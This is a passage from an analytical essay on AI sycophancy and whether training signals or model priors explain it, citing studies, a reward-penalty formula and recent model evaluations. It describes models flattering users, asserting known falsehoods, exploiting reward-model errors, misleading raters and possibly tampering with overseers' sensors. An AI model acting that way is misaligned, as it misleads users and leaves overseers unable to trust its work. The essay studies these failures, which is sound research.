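The reply is weakest on that earlier training, because a preference model can't have caused the sycophancy that many models show before RLHF begins. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged in a summary of their work that "the reality is not as clean as the theory", and that factors besides human feedback seemed to play a part. The formula has the same gap, since it multiplies a model's starting odds but doesn't explain where a starting rate of 30% came from.

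A defender can extend the reply to the text that models imitate, including web forums and example answers written by chatbots that already flatter. If a model is trained to imitate agreeable text, it has again learned what it was trained to do.

This is a reasonable extension, but it makes the reply harder to test. Everything a network learns comes from its data, its rewards and the way it learns from them, so someone can blame any failure on a flawed training signal. That explanation can be tested only if researchers measure the signal separately and use it to predict behaviour, as Shapira and colleagues did for rewards. Doing that for a large share of the web would be much harder.

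The web text that may have taught models to be sycophantic also taught the language models of 2023 to judge moral questions. Pope and Belrose cited that ability as evidence that values are easy to learn. If a model picks up both honesty and agreeableness from that text, and developers then reward both, Pope's comparative claim implies that honesty should usually govern its decisions.

There are good reasons to expect that models will often learn to agree with the user instead. The user's opinion is usually in the prompt, and a model can repeat it on any subject without working out whether it is true. Most training examples also don't distinguish agreement from truthfulness. Suppose users are right 90% of the time. A model that always agrees with them will be truthful in 90% of conversations, and only the other 10% can teach it the difference. Raters are most likely to make mistakes in those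 conversations. If they prefer the wrong answer in three out of ten of them, 7% of all examples reward honesty over agreement and 3% reward the reverse.

Experiments on OLMo 3 by Blank, Yang and their colleagues suggest that it takes little to make a model agree with users. The model learned to give in without explicit examples, and it agreed more with users' opinions after reinforcement learning that involved no human approval. But that reinforcement learning did not reward honest disagreement about opinions either, so agreement increased where training gave no signal, not where it rewarded truth.

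Other results show that models readily learn to disagree when trained to. OLMo 3 almost stopped giving in to users when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on its preference pairs. Wei and colleagues came closer to directly testing whether honesty generalises. In their larger models, the training carried over to false sums but much less to questions of opinion.

A better test would reward truth whenever a user contradicts the facts, apply strong optimisation pressure, and then look for sycophancy on unrelated subjects. If it persisted there, a defender could no longer blame the reward. Without such a test, the flawed-signal reply explains well why RLHF sometimes increases sycophancy and often fails to remove it, but it is a poor defence of the idea that values are easier to internalise than their rivals, because it works only if a model readily learns to seek agreement from a signal that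 also rewards truth.

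## If the training signal is at fault, is the optimistic claim safe?

If the training signal is to blame for sycophancy, and models would have learned honesty easily from a better one, then sycophancy would not refute Pope and Belrose's claim about values. But their confidence that AI will turn out aligned might still be misplaced, because developers have to train models with the signals they have. Sam Marks raised this problem in a 2023 comment on Byrnes's essay.

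Marks worried that training an AI to give answers that look good to evaluators, rather than answers they actually want, could teach it to deceive its overseers systematically. For example, it might introduce subtle errors that earn too high a score, or tamper with the sensors that overseers rely on. Arguments about how easily networks learn values don't address this. If training systematically rewards looking good over being good, he wrote, "good priors won't save us". Priors here are a network's built-in tendencies to learn some things more easily than others.

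He allowed one exception, in which developers stop training before the model has learned to deceive them. But he wanted a stronger case that the model would by then be aligned robustly enough for them to be happy to stop.

### How much a good start helps

The odds formula from Shapira and colleagues makes both the argument and the exception exact. The table gives the rate of false agreement after training at three levels of optimisation pressure (β), when agreeing has a reward advantage of Δ = 0.5.

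| Rate before training | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 13% |

A model that starts out agreeing falsely only 1% of the time hardly changes under weak pressure, but under strong pressure it agrees falsely more than half the time. A lower starting rate only delays this. The model that starts at 1% reaches 50% at a β of about 9.2, and one that starts at 0.1% reaches it at about 13.8, so each tenfold reduction in the starting rate raises the β needed by about 4.6.

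Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost no effect on sycophancy if a model is confident in what it knows regardless of what the user believes. This holds at any moderate optimization pressure (β), and it is the best support their theory gives to Pope and Belrose. Stopping training early amounts to keeping β low enough for this to hold. But β multiplies the whole reward, so a developer who keeps it low also gets less of the helpfulness that the reward was meant to produce.

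But Marks's argument holds only if the training signal *systematically* favours the wrong thing. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on some prompts and correction on most, and the formula can't predict how a model trained on such a mixture would behave.

### Valuing the approval itself

Marks had a second worry, which applies even if the signal contains no errors. Suppose an AI knows that overseers have a thumbs-up button, and that during training they press it exactly when they are happy. The AI could come to value either people's happiness or the pressing of the button, and it would receive the same rewards. Marks acknowledged that a network's leanings do matter here. Pope would expect them to favour human values. Marks thought the two goals might be about equally simple for an AI that understands the world well. He also noted that many people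 become addicted to things, which looked to him like a drive to stimulate their own reward circuitry.

He also expected both problems to appear suddenly as models grow. Training can reward tricking an overseer only once a model is capable of it, and a model can't value a button before it has learned that the button exists. If so, a weaker model's good behaviour is little evidence of how its successors will behave, which undercuts Pope's argument that models will learn values before they become dangerous.

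Marks later helped lead an experiment at Anthropic related to this worry. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model about errors that preference models supposedly make. The model began to exploit these errors only after further training had demonstrated and rewarded doing so. It then exploited other errors, including some that the training had never rewarded.

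### Repairing the signal

An optimist can answer that developers should fix the signal. This fits Pope and Belrose's case for control, though they did not write it about sycophancy. Once the signal is fixed, optimisation pressure also reduces sycophancy. If the reward for correcting the user is 0.5 higher than the reward for agreeing, a model that starts out agreeing falsely 30% of the time does so about 0.3% of the time at β = 10.

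One commenter in a forum discussion of sycophancy proposed an easy fix, in which developers would tell raters to look out for sycophancy, show them a few good and bad examples, and train the model on questions where it is likely to flatter. The commenter guessed that this would remove most of the sycophancy found in the usual tests, because ordinary people can easily recognise it. On this view, critics of human feedback should look for bad behaviour that raters miss even with an AI's help and that simple instructions don't fix.

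This is convincing for an assistant that overpraises a bad poem or abandons a correct answer as soon as someone objects, but less so for the hardest misconceptions in Sharma's experiments. Those sometimes fooled the crowd-workers, although letting the workers look things up would probably have helped. The commenter accepted that raters might still miss subtler sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the reward instead of the raters:

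corrected reward = r − λA

A is 1 if the answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. They derive the smallest λ that stops training from increasing false agreement, so that training changes as little else as possible. If every agreeing answer has the same advantage Δ, this λ equals Δ. A penalty of 0.5 would cancel the advantage in the table, and the model would stay at its starting rate however strong the pressure. This would protect a model that starts at 1%, but lowering the rate of a model that starts at 30% would take a larger penalty.

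With real rewards, the right penalty differs from prompt to prompt. Calculating each one would take a lot of computation, and the results might not work for new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts.

Measuring A is harder. Developers could use another language model or train a small classifier to detect whether an answer agrees with the user. But users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief through what it mentions. Any detector will make mistakes, and training against it may teach the model to exploit them. Developers must also know when the user is wrong, or the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right.

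Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to find markers of sycophancy inside a preference model. They then subtracted a penalty for these markers from the reward, and best-of-N sampling with the corrected reward produced less sycophantic answers from several open models.

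### How sycophantic are recent models?

Developers have reduced sycophancy considerably since the GPT-4o incident, at least on their own tests. On one such test, GPT-4o scored 14.5 for sycophancy, the main version of GPT-5 scored 5.2, and the version that reasons before answering scored 4 (Wizwand, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*). Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1.

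Models released in 2026 give a more mixed picture. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report on testing that accompanies a new model, Anthropic called sycophancy "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, although "wet blanket" replies became slightly more common. One would expect that side effect from pushing a model away from agreement instead of towards accuracy. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a more powerful model, Anthropic reported that it was "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions in the system prompt to assert things it knew to be false. The business running a chatbot usually writes the system prompt, so the model was deferring to someone other than the user.

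Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real conversations by running an automatic classifier on those in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage from the company that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It flagged sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On these two subjects, Claude can rarely check what the user tells it, and there is often no agreed right answer for a rater to reward.

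Independent researchers have found much higher rates with a broader definition. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published a study of 11 models in *Science* in March 2026 (summarised in Korean in Lee 2026, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*). They compared the models' replies to real requests for advice with people's replies. People endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where most commenters had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

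Siding with someone in a quarrel differs from endorsing a false statement, and a kind friend might do it too. But politeness alone doesn't explain why a model would excuse half of the people whom most readers condemned.

The same study included an experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again. This complicates the easy fix of training hired raters to mark flattery down, because millions of users rate their own conversations without such training, and they seem to like flattery.

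It is hard to tell which remedies produced the improvements, because each new model differs from the last in many ways. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o incident with a new system prompt telling the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", as a stopgap while it restored the older version. OpenAI also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks.

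The improvement gives the optimists real evidence that developers can correct a bad signal once they notice it. But all of these tests rely on a person or a classifier that recognises sycophancy.

### Errors that raters miss

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the failure Marks had predicted. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program and raters had ten minutes to test it.

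The researchers trained the story model once with a preference model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and once with a general one fitted to people's choices between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests available, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

After RLHF, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was barely more correct. With the specialised preference model, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The story models learned to pick out misleading evidence or invent it. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the mistakes people usually check for.

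These results would strongly support Marks if they came from ordinary RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the set-up. The preference models never received the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The model in training received only the beginning. Using GPT-4o as a judge, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. Even before RLHF, the model already chose answer B 88.5% of the time.

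Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three training runs, using the general preference model. They showed both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original run it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the model or prompts as well as on the missing text.

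Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two versions, although they found that roughly a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues said they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often work with incomplete information. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper never mentions this choice. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the 2024 experiments show how often it happens when developers use hired raters.

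The 2024 paper is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but together the two studies help us assess Marks's argument. When the preference model could compare an argument with the story, training on its scores made the trained model much more accurate. When it couldn't, accuracy did little to increase the trained model's reward. We would expect this under both the flawed-signal reply and Marks's argument. They differ over how often the people who supervise advanced AI will have to judge arguments without seeing the material needed to check them.

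Marks thought the answer depended on how capable the AI is. He was "very optimistic" about staying safe with language models not much smarter than the smartest humans. He worried about far smarter systems, which developers would align in a laboratory and then release into a world where people can't monitor most of what the systems do.

Under Pope and Belrose's plan, each generation of AIs would help control the next, giving raters better help as their task got harder. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Marks, thought this would work if each generation could make the next one properly aligned. He doubted that anything weaker would be enough, since an AI might behave well on every task people can check and turn against them on tasks they can't. Marks agreed there were reasonable hopes for the plan but thought that putting its risk of failure below 1% required a concrete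 proposal. He guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose.

Sycophancy in the assistant itself could also weaken the plan. A rater who has mistaken a wrong answer for a right one needs an assistant that will disagree, but one that defers to the rater's first impression will approve the wrong answer too.
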